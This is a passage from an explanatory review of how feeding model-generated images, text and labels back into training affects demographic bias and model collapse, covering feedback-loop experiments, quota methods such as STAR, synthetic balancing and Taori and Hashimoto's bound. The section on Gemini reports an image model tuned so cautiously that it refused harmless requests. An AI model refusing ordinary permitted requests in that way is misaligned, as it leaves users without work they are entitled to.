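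### Two explanations for the mixed results

Chen and colleagues suggest that the original datasets may already have had the same bias as the generator. If women make up the same share of the generated images as of the photographs, then by the mixture formula given earlier, a developer can replace any number of photographs with generated images without changing that share.

To check this explanation, the researchers looked at the demographic counts for the original photographs. The CC3M test set has 3,166 images of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. COCO's has 9,873 and 1,096, and far more men than women. A generator would have to be very skewed to make these proportions much worse. However, the researchers didn't count the groups in the generated images, so the two sets can't be compared. Equal totals could also hide stereotyped roles. The researchers suspect that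 Stable Diffusion exaggerated links between skin tone and setting, which would explain why ClipCap's leakage increased.

Their other explanation is that Stable Diffusion drew faces badly. It often blurred them when a picture showed several people, and a model can't learn to associate an activity with women if the faces are too blurred to show who is a woman. The researchers looked through the generated images and found many blurred faces. They also found stereotyped pictures, especially when a caption contained a culturally specific word such as "turban". They suggest that blurring may have reduced gender and age bias while stereotyping increased ethnic bias. But the age gap in search grew, so blurring can't fully explain the results.

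A controlled test would be better than looking through images. Researchers could blur the faces in real photographs to the same degree, retrain the model and check whether the gender gap shrinks.

Another measure in the paper gives the explanation mixed support. It counts how often OpenCLIP matches a face more closely with "a photo of a person" than with a description that names the person's group. For gender, this share rose from about 65% to 100% as generated images replaced the photographs, as expected from blurred faces. For ethnicity, it fell from about 50% to between 11% and 18%, contrary to that expectation.

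Chen and colleagues warned that later generators might fix the blurring, and current ones do produce faces that models can tell apart. *VIGNETTE* (2025) used pictures from two newer generators, FLUX and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to test models that interpret images. With both generators, the models selected people of some identities, such as Chinese and Russian, less often than others, so they must have detected cues about identity in the pictures. Blurring is unlikely to offer much protection in a dataset of such pictures.

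Clear faces don't necessarily increase bias, though. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models example pictures with captions before asking them to caption a new one. Replacing the example photographs with images generated by FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reduced gender bias and barely affected caption quality. The models also mentioned gender less often, but bias was lower even among the captions that did mention it. The generated images were only examples in a prompt, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn by training on them.

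The blurred-face explanation would therefore probably not hold if the experiment were repeated with today's generators. The explanation based on matching skews might still hold, but only for some generators, because they differ widely in how often they show women.

### A loop over ten generations

Chen and colleagues never retrained the image generator, so they tested only one round of the loop. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran up to ten:

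1. A generator learns from the original images and produces new ones.
2. The researchers filter out poor images and add the rest to the original dataset.
3. Classifiers train on the combined data, and so does the next generator.
4. Each later generator adds new images, and the oldest generated images drop out once the store is full.

The original images stayed in the dataset. The researchers tested several classifiers, from small to large, and ran each experiment three times. The groups they studied were colours and types of object, not people.

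| Images | What the researchers tested for bias | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Gaps between three colours | Mostly rose | Average gaps steady or slightly smaller |
| Small photographs, classifiers trained from scratch | Gaps between types of object within a class | Fell in some models, by up to 20% | Most gaps shrank |
| Small photographs, classifiers pretrained on other images | The same gaps | Fell faster | More models got worse |
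| Objects with typical backgrounds | Reliance on the background | Fell in larger models | Reliance decreased |

The best support for this view comes from the coloured digits. In one version, the researchers applied the colours unevenly, so the original data was already biased, but the average gaps still didn't grow over ten generations. The gaps did grow in Wyllie and colleagues' digit loops, but most of those loops used no original images after the start.

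The other results are harder to interpret because accuracy often fell too. In the test with backgrounds, the generated images became much less realistic in the third generation, and the classifiers may have relied less on backgrounds because the images showed them poorly.

Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture about why the results vary. They suppose that each generation multiplies the bias by a factor *A*:

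*A* = (1 − *γ*) × (1 + *δ*<sub>D</sub> + *δ*<sub>Q</sub>(1 − *q*) + *δ*<sub>U</sub>*u*)

Here *γ* is the classifier's ability to resist bias, *q* is the quality of the generated images, and *u* is how far the generator overproduces common cases. The three *δ* terms set the contributions of hidden bias in the dataset, poor image quality and overproduction. Over ten generations, bias grows by 63% if *A* is 1.05 and shrinks by 40% if *A* is 0.95.

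The researchers didn't estimate any of these quantities, so the formula can't predict what a particular loop will do. The formula also implies that a loop that starts without bias never develops any, but one of Wyllie and colleagues' loops started with equal numbers of high and low digits and developed a large imbalance.

Bias might instead settle at a level that depends on the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small Gemma model write instructions, then used its output as prompts for three rounds. They counted a text as biased if its meaning was much closer to one gender's typical occupations than to the other's. The share of biased texts rose from 8.0% to 10.9% when they started from a set with little bias, and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% when they started from a heavily biased set. If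 models pull text towards their own level of bias, the same model could make one dataset more biased and another less biased.

The evidence that bias settles at a fixed level is weak. Kattamuri and colleagues put this level at 11–13%, but the heavily biased set was still well above that after three rounds. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the low-bias set and barely changed in the high-bias one. The researchers never retrained the model, so the experiment covers only part of a feedback loop.

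### Keeping human data

A small share of human data can make a large difference. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, ClipCap's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell only from 105.0 to 102.4 when generated images replaced 80% of the photographs, but fell to 84.6 when they replaced all of them.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied how human data affects model collapse, using three kinds of loop:

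- In the *fully synthetic loop*, each new model trains only on the output of earlier models.
- In the *synthetic augmentation loop*, each model trains on generated data plus the same fixed set of real data.
- In the *fresh data loop*, each model trains on generated data plus real data that no earlier model has used.

In the fully synthetic loop, a generator of face images lost quality and diversity within five generations. Each model learns from a limited sample that misses some rare cases, and the next model never sees those cases. Many developers also tune generators to produce typical, good-looking pictures. In the experiments, this tuning preserved quality but made diversity disappear faster.

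Adding the fixed set of real faces only slowed the decline, but new real data could stop it. In one simulation with a simple statistical model, each generation trained on 100 new real examples and 900 generated ones, and the error levelled off at a point that didn't depend on the first model. Too much generated data still did harm, and the safe amount of generated data didn't keep rising as more real data was added.

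Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the usual experiments are unrealistic because they discard old data, whereas new pages on the web are added to old ones. The researchers trained series of small language models on short stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated alongside the originals.

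They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let *E* be the first model's error. If data is replaced, the error of the *n*th model is:

*n* × *E*

If equal-sized batches accumulate, it is:

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth model's error is therefore ten times the first model's with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its random errors move the model a tenth as far. Because the test squares the error, the batch contributes only a hundredth as much.

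These findings seem to conflict with those of Alemohammad and colleagues, whose face generator got worse even though they kept every real photograph and a growing pool of generated ones in its training data. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data as failure, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit. The face generator in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' study also slowly got worse.

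Other work generally supports the milder view of collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that, in a simple model, the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the size of the dataset, so total collapse poses virtually no threat at present. The calculation doesn't cover how quickly rare cases disappear. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train only on generated data without collapsing, if the data comes from a stable source. However, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh data slowed but didn't stop the loss of diversity in a language model's output.

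### What human data does for bias

These studies of collapse measured error, quality and diversity, not demographic bias. The closest evidence comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' face generator, which under accumulation still produced both women and men but stopped producing glasses and accessories. A model may therefore keep producing large groups while losing less common features. A stable source of generated data can also be consistently biased.

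The proof about accumulation concerns random errors, which tend to cancel, but demographic bias can push in the same direction every time. Suppose the human data shows 50% women, and every generator shows women 2 percentage points less often than the data it learned from. If each model's output replaces the earlier data, the tenth model trains on data with 32% women. If the outputs are instead added to the earlier data in equal-sized batches, the figure is about 46%. By the hundredth model, it has fallen to about 42% and keeps falling, because the original human data makes up an ever smaller share. Accumulation slows this kind of drift a great deal but doesn't stop it. A steady supply of new human data can stop it, and Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how much the bias can grow in that case.

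Human data is also skewed. Keeping the photographs in IdenProf, where 19.4% of the people are women, would hold later datasets near that figure. If the human data barely covers a group, judging generated data against it can do harm. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied developers who keep only generated examples that resemble their own real data. When the real data was incomplete, this selection removed rare cases and sped up collapse.

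### The reply from researchers who expect growth

Researchers who expect bias to grow can object that a single round of replacement is weak evidence about what happens over many generations. Chen and colleagues never trained the generator on its own images. If each round widened a gap by half a point, their measures would probably have missed it, but after ten rounds the gap would be 5 points wider. In several runs of the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the gap kept growing after the first round.

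Keeping the original data doesn't always prevent this. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, had language models continue news articles and then trained them on the results. The share of right-leaning continuations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 56% to 71% over three generations, compared with 60% when it trained on real articles. In tests with a smaller model, accumulating data slowed the increase but didn't reverse it. On a second task, which measured whether models preferred uncreative answers, accumulating data kept bias close to the level seen when training on real data.

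Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a similar experiment with GPT-2, an older language model. Accumulation did not stop political bias from growing, even when collapse was controlled. These results show that preventing collapse and preventing bias can require different measures, although political leaning is not a demographic attribute.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups, as the IdenProf example showed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on unevenly coloured digits, VGG-19, one of the larger classifiers, improved in accuracy and on the average bias measures, but its accuracy on separate groups got substantially worse.

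When Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained models on maths answers the models had generated, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed while overall accuracy fell, much as in one of the biography runs.

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse will affect communities unequally and do most damage to marginalised groups and those with little data. The paper predicts this rather than measuring it, but a finding of "no clear trend" is least reassuring for these groups because they also have the fewest test examples.

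## The view that generated data can correct a skewed dataset

If a model's outputs become training data, whoever selects them can make the next dataset less skewed. A developer could, for example, generate extra biographies of female surgeons or keep only a balanced selection of generated portraits. A model trained on that data would then produce less skewed outputs, which could in turn be used for training.

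### Choosing which outputs to keep

Selection can have a large effect even when each choice is only slightly biased. Suppose an image generator shows women in half of its pictures of surgeons. Users see two pictures at a time and keep one. When one shows a woman and the other a man, they keep the picture of the man 60% of the time. If each new generator learns only from the pictures users kept, women's share falls to 45% after one round and about 11% after ten. If half of the training data instead comes from a fixed set of pictures, 50% of which show women, the share levels off at about 45%.

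Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove related results for a model in which users also come to prefer what they are shown. When training uses only chosen outputs, an item with a large enough head start eventually crowds out everything else. If each round also includes enough reference data from outside the loop, the final mix is the same from any starting point, so the developer can steer it by choosing the reference data. The researchers tested this on small photographs of objects and animals and on news text, not on demographic groups.

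Relying on users to choose has another weakness. Wei and Zhang (2025) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that a company could recruit people to pick outputs that spoil a rival's model. Explicit quotas are harder to manipulate this way.

### Filling quotas with STAR

Wyllie and colleagues tested quotas in the same chains of models in which they had found growing bias. Their algorithm, STAR, assembles each training batch, the small set of examples a model processes in one step:

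1. It draws enough examples for a batch, plus a reserve.
2. Models label each example by class and group, such as "high digit, green".
3. It fills an equal quota for every combination of class and group, as far as the examples allow.
4. It fills any places left over with random picks from the remaining examples.

For the coloured handwritten digits, each batch had 256 images and the reserve had another 64, or 25% of the batch size. In the original data, 35% of the images were green digits in the favourable class and 15% were red ones, with the proportions reversed in the other class. A typical draw of 320 images therefore contains two combinations of colour and class with 112 images each and two with 48. The quota is 64 per combination, so STAR takes 64 images from each large combination and all 48 from each small one. The remaining 32 places can only be filled from the large combinations.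 Each small combination rises from 15% of the batch to about 19%.

A reserve of about 171 images would balance this batch completely. The researchers call the reserve a "reparation budget" because it represents the resources needed for the correction. They chose the smallest reserve that made the random top-up shrink over the generations. This was 25% of the batch for most datasets and 33% for the coloured house numbers. Small corrections can add up because each classifier labels the data for the next.

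In the chains where only the classifiers changed, STAR reduced the demographic parity and equalised odds differences on both sets of digits and on the celebrity faces, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat on the house numbers. When half of the training data was real, STAR still helped, but much less, because the classifiers' labels had less influence.

In the chains where the generators changed too, balancing the generators' training data preserved the mix of groups and classes better than balancing the classifiers' data, but it did not always make the classifiers fairer. On the house numbers, it produced more evenly mixed images but larger gaps between colours than balancing the classifiers' data did. Repeated selection may also harm the group it is meant to help, since a rare example that passes through many generations has more chances to be mislabelled or distorted.

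STAR failed on FairFace, although the original photographs were roughly balanced by race. The first generator produced very few faces from some racial groups, so there weren't enough to fill the quotas. The quotas covered 28 combinations of two genders, seven races and two age bands, or about nine images of each in a batch of 256. If a generator produces one combination once in a thousand images, a draw of 320 will usually contain none. The model that labelled race was also much less accurate for every other group than for white people. The classifiers had large gaps between races with or without STAR.

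### When the target conflicts with equal error rates

On the handwritten digits, two measures of fairness moved in opposite directions after about 15 generations. The classifiers kept getting closer to STAR's target and the demographic parity difference kept falling, but the equalised odds difference began to rise.

This happens because the researchers measured errors against the original labels, which were favourable for 70% of green digits and 30% of red ones. A classifier that gives the favourable answer to half of each colour, and otherwise makes as few mistakes as possible, must reject 20 of every 70 green digits with a favourable label and accept 20 of every 70 red digits without one. Its true and false positive rates each differ by 29 percentage points between the colours, even though its demographic parity difference is zero.

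Whether this is a failure depends on how far one trusts the original labels. STAR is based on *algorithmic reparation*, the idea that models should compensate groups harmed by past discrimination, even if this means treating groups unequally. It is reasonable to distrust labels that record past hiring decisions, but not a biography's occupation label, because the share of women in surgery doesn't affect whether a particular person is a surgeon.

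### Generating the missing examples

Developers can also generate new examples for the combinations of group and label that have too few. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, tested this in a simulation with two groups. Group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative training examples, and group B had 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative. Full balancing raised every combination to 3,000. The researchers created the new examples with SMOTE, which interpolates between similar existing ones, and compared this with giving existing examples more weight.

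They also tested an adaptive method, which changes the amount of synthetic data in one combination at a time. It keeps the change that most reduces the true positive rate gap on real examples held back from training, provided accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point compared with training without synthetic data. The table shows averages over 200 runs.

| Training data | True positive rate gap (points) | Accuracy |
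|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 61.9% |
| Fully balanced by weighting | 23.6 | 73.5% |
| Fully balanced with synthetic data | 21.4 | 75.6% |
| Adaptive amounts of synthetic data | 14.5 | 75.3% |

At best, synthetic data roughly halved the gap. Balancing gives every combination the same number of examples, but it doesn't make positive examples equally easy to recognise in both groups. Accuracy improved partly because the test set also had equal numbers of every combination. When people appear in their original proportions, a classifier trained on the original data may be more accurate.

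Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, to predict reoffending and compared men with women. Full balancing reduced the gap, and adaptive amounts of generated data reduced it further. But once they set a separate decision threshold for each sex, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data.

Generated images can help too, if there are enough real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) scored disease classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real images averaged 0.78 but scored only 0.17 for the worst-served subgroup. Training on 40,000 real images and 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic ones raised the average to 0.85 and the worst score to 0.31. Training on a smaller, class-balanced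 set of real images raised the worst score only to 0.20 and lowered the average to 0.73. With only 500 real images, however, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones made the results worse.

The correction was only partial, since the worst-served subgroup still scored far below the average. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors can learn the quirks of a particular image generator, so fairness gains from synthetic faces may not carry over to real footage.

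The generator can also introduce a new skew. Salarian and Zhang (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, found that several models for generating health records produced too many patients from some demographic subgroups and too few from others, compared with the real records. Adding examples of the small subgroups before training the generator improved the balance.

### Data that looks fair can train an unfair model

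In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) argue for doing more than balancing the numbers. Many people who train models on public data don't know that it is biased or how to correct it, so a publisher could build a fairness requirement into the generator and release synthetic data that all of them can use safely.

They also explain how generated data can hide bias. Suppose an employer has always rejected applicants with a career break and accepted all others, and 40% of female applicants and 10% of male ones have had a break. A publisher copies the records but assigns each person's gender at random. If there are equal numbers of women and men, 25% of each gender now appears to have had a break and the employer appears to have accepted 75% of each, so an audit of this dataset finds no gender bias.

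Changing the gender labels removed the evidence of the bias from the dataset but not its cause, so a model trained on the dataset still learns to reject people with career breaks. When real people apply, the model accepts 60% of the women and 90% of the men. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which fails the 80% rule, a US guideline for detecting discriminatory selection.

Some generators avoid this by modelling which attributes influence which others and removing the unfair influences. But the publisher then needs to know where people will use the resulting model, which is often impossible. Removing an attribute's influence can also make predictions less accurate. Testing the finished model on real people's data is therefore better evidence of fairness than any property of the synthetic dataset.

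### Which share to aim for

Correcting a skewed dataset requires choosing a target, and that choice can matter more than the method. *Bias in Bios* contains biographies of 1,972 female and 11,301 male surgeons. The table shows how many biographies of women a developer would need to generate to reach each target while keeping all the existing biographies.

| Target | Share of women | Generated biographies to add | Share of the women's biographies that are generated |
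|---|---|---|---|
| Data as found | 14.9% | 0 | 0% |
| US workforce, 2023 | 20.0% | about 850 | 30% |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 9,329 | 83% |

The argument for equal shares is that the classifier can no longer use gender as a shortcut and trains on as many female surgeons as male ones. Equal shares also avoid treating the result of past exclusion as a standard. However, a model would have written most of the women's biographies, so any stereotypes in them would affect what the classifier learns about female surgeons. Discarding 9,329 of the men's biographies instead would avoid generated text but lose 70% of the surgeon biographies.

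Workforce statistics are a better target for a model meant to describe the world as it is. Matching them would correct the tendency of web data to show too few women and would give viewers a realistic impression of the profession. But this target would keep women at a fifth of surgeons even if discrimination helped produce that figure. It also changes with the country and the year.

Developers who leave the data as found don't have to guess people's gender or add invented biographies. Researchers who study how the web portrays surgeons need the original proportions, and other users can still apply their own weights. However, those proportions also result from choices, such as which pages to crawl and which examples to filter out, and a developer who leaves them alone accepts those choices.

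Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas in STAR but doubted that any demographic mix could be neutrally defined as the best. The model's purpose can narrow the choice. A tool that finds surgeons for job openings should recognise women and men equally well, which favours equal shares in training, while one that estimates how many surgeons are women should reproduce the real figure.

### Google's correction to Gemini

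A target can also be reasonable for most requests and wrong for some. In February 2024, Google introduced a feature in its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may not want them all to be one ethnicity.

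The tuning also affected requests where the context ruled out such a range. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to show white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after the launch. Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, blamed tuning that had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and a model that had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

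OpenAI had earlier corrected for bias in DALL-E 2's pictures by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, object that this made the pictures more diverse but left the bias in the model. The correction could still reach later models if they train on the pictures people publish.

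Both companies changed a model's outputs rather than its training data, but quotas for a dataset can cause the same problem as Gemini's tuning. A developer who makes half of all pictured surgeons women would also change the pictures captioned "surgeons in 1850". To avoid this, the developer would need to label the historical setting as well as the job and gender, and apply the quota only where the caption leaves open who the person could be.

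## What decides whether bias grows: copying or exaggerating the training data

A developer who has chosen a target, such as equal numbers of female and male surgeons, still needs the next model to keep to it. If each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, adding its outputs to the dataset leaves those proportions unchanged, but if each model exaggerates them even slightly, the next one trains on more skewed data. In 2022, Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far this skew can grow, and their result explains much of the disagreement between the experiments.

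### A dataset that grows each round

They assume a developer who never throws data away. The dataset starts with human-labelled examples. Each round adds *m* more human-labelled examples and *k* examples labelled by the current model. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the whole dataset, and that model labels the next *k* examples.

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 of the pictures discussed earlier, of female healthcare workers with nothing to show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Of these, 2,000 are labelled "nurse" and 1,000 "doctor". Each round adds 1,000 more pictures. People label 200 of the new pictures, about 133 as nurses, and the model labels the other 800.

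A model that always picks the likelier label calls all 800 women nurses. The dataset then has about 2,933 nurses among 4,000 pictures, or 73.3%. Every later batch is 93.3% nurses, so the share of nurses in the whole dataset climbs towards that figure. If the model instead samples, which here means answering "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the share stays the same on average.

| Rounds | Nurses, if the model picks the likelier label | Nurses, if the model samples |
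|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 92.6% | 66.7% |
| Limit | 93.3% | 66.7% |

Both models may have learned that a picture like this has a two-thirds chance of showing a nurse. They differ only in how they turn that probability into a label.

Always answering "nurse" is right for 66.7% of these pictures, while sampling is right for only 55.6%. That makes it the better rule for guessing about a single photograph, even though it makes the dataset more biased. But it gets every doctor wrong, while sampling correctly identifies a third of them.

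### How far the skew can go

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *calibrated* if the models it produces show, on average, the same skew as their training data. The calibration error, *δ*, is an upper limit on the average difference between the models' skew and the data's. This limit must hold for every possible labelling of the same pictures, because the loop keeps changing the labels. For example, a method would not be safe if it reproduced a 67% share but turned 75% into 90%.

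Elsewhere in machine learning, "calibration" usually means that events a model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A model can meet that standard and still label every woman whose occupation is ambiguous a nurse. Perhaps for this reason, Taori and Hashimoto's 2023 version calls the property "uniform faithfulness" instead.

To see where the limit comes from, let *b* be the dataset's excess skew, in percentage points above the human labels. A model trained on this dataset has an excess of at most *b* + *δ*. The next batch mixes *k* of its labels with *m* human labels, which have no excess, so the batch as a whole has an excess of at most:

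*k* × (*b* + *δ*) / (*m* + *k*)

While this is larger than *b*, new batches pull the dataset upwards. The pull stops when the two are equal, which happens at:

*b* = (*k* / *m*) × *δ*

The dataset starts with no excess and never passes this point. A model trained on it can add one more error of its own, so the excess in the model's labels never exceeds:

(*k* / *m*) × *δ* + *δ* = ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*

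The multiplier is 1 divided by the human share of new labels, so it is 2 when people supply half of them and 5 when they supply a fifth. When people supply none, there is no limit.

Suppose the nurse model exaggerates by only 2 points, and people still label 200 of every 1,000 new pictures. The dataset can then drift by at most 8 points, to 74.7%, and the model's labels by at most 10, to 76.7%. The drift would be slow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset. Even if the model exaggerated by the full 2 points every time, the dataset would drift only about half of those 8 points in 100 rounds.

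The formula is little help for large errors. The model that always answers "nurse" starts with an error of 33 points, and the formula gives five times that, or 167 points, even though a share can't exceed 100%. The proof also assumes that the error doesn't increase as the dataset grows, which is plausible for a well-tuned model but not guaranteed.

### Three experiments

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on image classes, gender labels and text. In each case they compared the results from rounds of the loop with the bound, and used the first model's error to estimate *δ*.

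The image test used small pictures of animals and vehicles. Half were dogs, which outnumbered each other class nine to one. The dataset grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000 over 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, because the later classifiers had far more data. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias, though it was small in this test.

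This classifier did better than the nurse example might suggest, given that it always gave its top answer. The researchers explain this with a conjecture from earlier work that classifiers which fit every training example tend to behave like samplers. If a third of a group of near-identical pictures are labelled "doctor" and the classifier has memorised each one, a new picture will most closely resemble a memorised doctor about a third of the time. This should happen only for skews between groups that the classifier can easily tell apart, as it can with dogs.

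Growth in the dataset also helped limit the bias. When the researchers trained each new classifier on a random subset no larger than the original dataset, so that its error could not shrink, the bias grew more and came closer to the bound.

The gender test used imSitu, the dataset behind the 2017 finding that a model exaggerated the share of women in cooking pictures. The test covered activities in which women were 60–80% of the people, and 70% overall. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labeled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and to 95% when they supplied half.

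Twenty of those 25 to 27 points were present before any model output entered the data, and the loop added the other 5 to 7. The extra human labels changed the result by only 2 points because the predictions were already close to 100%. With an initial error of 20 points, the bound allows an eventual female share of 110% or 170%, both above the possible maximum, so it correctly indicated instability but was too loose to show where the loop would end.

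In activities where 20–40% of the people were women, the female share of the predictions fell below 10%. Skews towards women and towards men both grew, so an audit of the overall total could have missed them.

For text, the researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web. They compared *nucleus sampling*, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Models generated 80% of the new completions over 13 rounds.

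| Measure | Human text | Nucleus sampling, start to end | Beam search, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% to 14.5% | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

With beam search, the number of quotation marks, a rough measure of repetitive text, more than doubled, which is more than the bound allows for this number of rounds. However, the first model's error is only a low estimate of *δ*, and beam search's error may not stay the same once the data changes. Toxicity fell. Most human completions weren't toxic, so a search for the most probable text tends to leave toxic ones out. Favoring probable outputs, which turns female doctors into nurses, can therefore also remove content that developers don't want.

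The researchers then trained the beam-search model five times as long, so that it would fit its training text closely and behave more like a sampler. It produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. But 25% of its five-token sequences came straight from the training text, up from 11%, and its writing was less coherent. The result is persuasive evidence for the theory, but few developers would accept these side effects.

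None of the text measures concern demographic groups. Only the gender result bears directly on demographic bias, and it is also where the first model departed furthest from its training data.

### When the inputs change too

The theory assumes that models change only the labels, while people keep taking the same kinds of photographs however software tags them. This is reasonable for photo tags, but not for a loop in which one image generator learns from another's pictures, because the pictures themselves change. In the chains of generators that Wyllie and colleagues built, men disappeared from the celebrity faces, which a limit on labelling errors could not have ruled out.

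Taori and Hashimoto list other simplifications. They hold the human data constant, although new products change what people photograph. They also hold the model's share of new data constant, although the release of ChatGPT probably raised it quickly. They assume that people post every output, when in practice people choose which ones to post. Finally, they follow a single model, whereas a translation system's output may train an image model.

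The multiplier rises with the share of each round's new material that models make. If that share were 24%, the same as the share of web pages with AI text in August 2026, the multiplier would be about 1.3. At 50% it would be 2, and at 90% it would be 10. The same increase in share therefore raises the multiplier more when the share is already high.

### Whether image generators exaggerate

The theory can apply to an image generator if the prompt counts as the input and the picture as the label. The test is then whether the generator's pictures for "a photo of an engineer" show women as often as the training pictures of engineers do. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* tested this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from the LAION collection of captioned web images. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and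 compared them with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation.

The study measured amplification as how much further the output was from an even split than the training data. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% in the output, the distance from an even split grows from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The initial average was 12.57 points, which suggested that the generator greatly exaggerated the bias in its training data.

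But captions contain information that the prompts lack. About 60% of the captions mentioned the person's gender, and people seem to mention it most when it is unexpected. Captions included gender words for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose 20 of 100 training pictures of mechanics show women. At those rates, about 14 of the women and 24 of the men have a gender word in the caption. The remaining captions, which just say "mechanic", describe about 6 women and 56 men, so women are about 10% of that group. A generator that copied its data perfectly would therefore show about 10% women when someone typed "mechanic". Comparing that figure with all 100 pictures would make it look as though the generator had halved women's share.

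The researchers therefore made the captions and prompts more alike, step by step.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

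The 0.68 figure makes the generator look better than it is, because when a caption says "female mechanic", the generator only has to follow the instruction, which it did 98% of the time. The last row is a fairer test, but its captions can still hint at gender by mentioning a beard or a type of clothing. For the short prompts people might type, 4.35 is the more relevant estimate, though it may still include differences that the researchers did not remove. It also varied a lot with the wording. Amplification stayed at 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" but fell to 1.11 for "a photo of the face of".

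The averages are incomplete because the researchers left out occupations in which the training pictures leaned towards one gender and the generated ones towards the other. They also used CLIP to infer gender, and Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to read its prompts, so the two models could share a bias. Still, the steady fall from 12.57 is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from how the training and generated pictures were compared.

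The difference between captions and prompts still affects later datasets. If 100 generated pictures of mechanics, 10% of them women, are added to the original 100 on the web, women fall from 20% of the total to 15%, even though the generator exaggerated nothing. This effect stops by itself because the pictures captioned just "mechanic" are still 10% women, so the next generator has no stronger skew to copy. A generator that exaggerated would push that group below 10%, and the next generator would learn from that lower share.

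### The same generator can do either

Generators trained without prompts allow a cleaner test of whether a model copies or exaggerates bias in its training data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained several on celebrity faces and on clothing, generated 10,000 pictures from each saved version, and labeled both the real and the generated pictures with the same classifier. They then compared how often each attribute appeared in the two sets. For attributes with a clear yes or no, the smallest average shift was 0.7 percentage points for faces and 1.0 for clothing. For attributes that come in degrees, it was 3.3 points for faces and 4.7 for clothing.

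Much of that second group's shift may come from the measurement, because many pictures lie close to the line between yes and no, and a slight change moves many of them across it. Even so, BigGAN, an older type of generator, shifted the shares more than a diffusion model (the type that includes Stable Diffusion) with similar image quality. On the whole, though, generators of this kind come close to copying.

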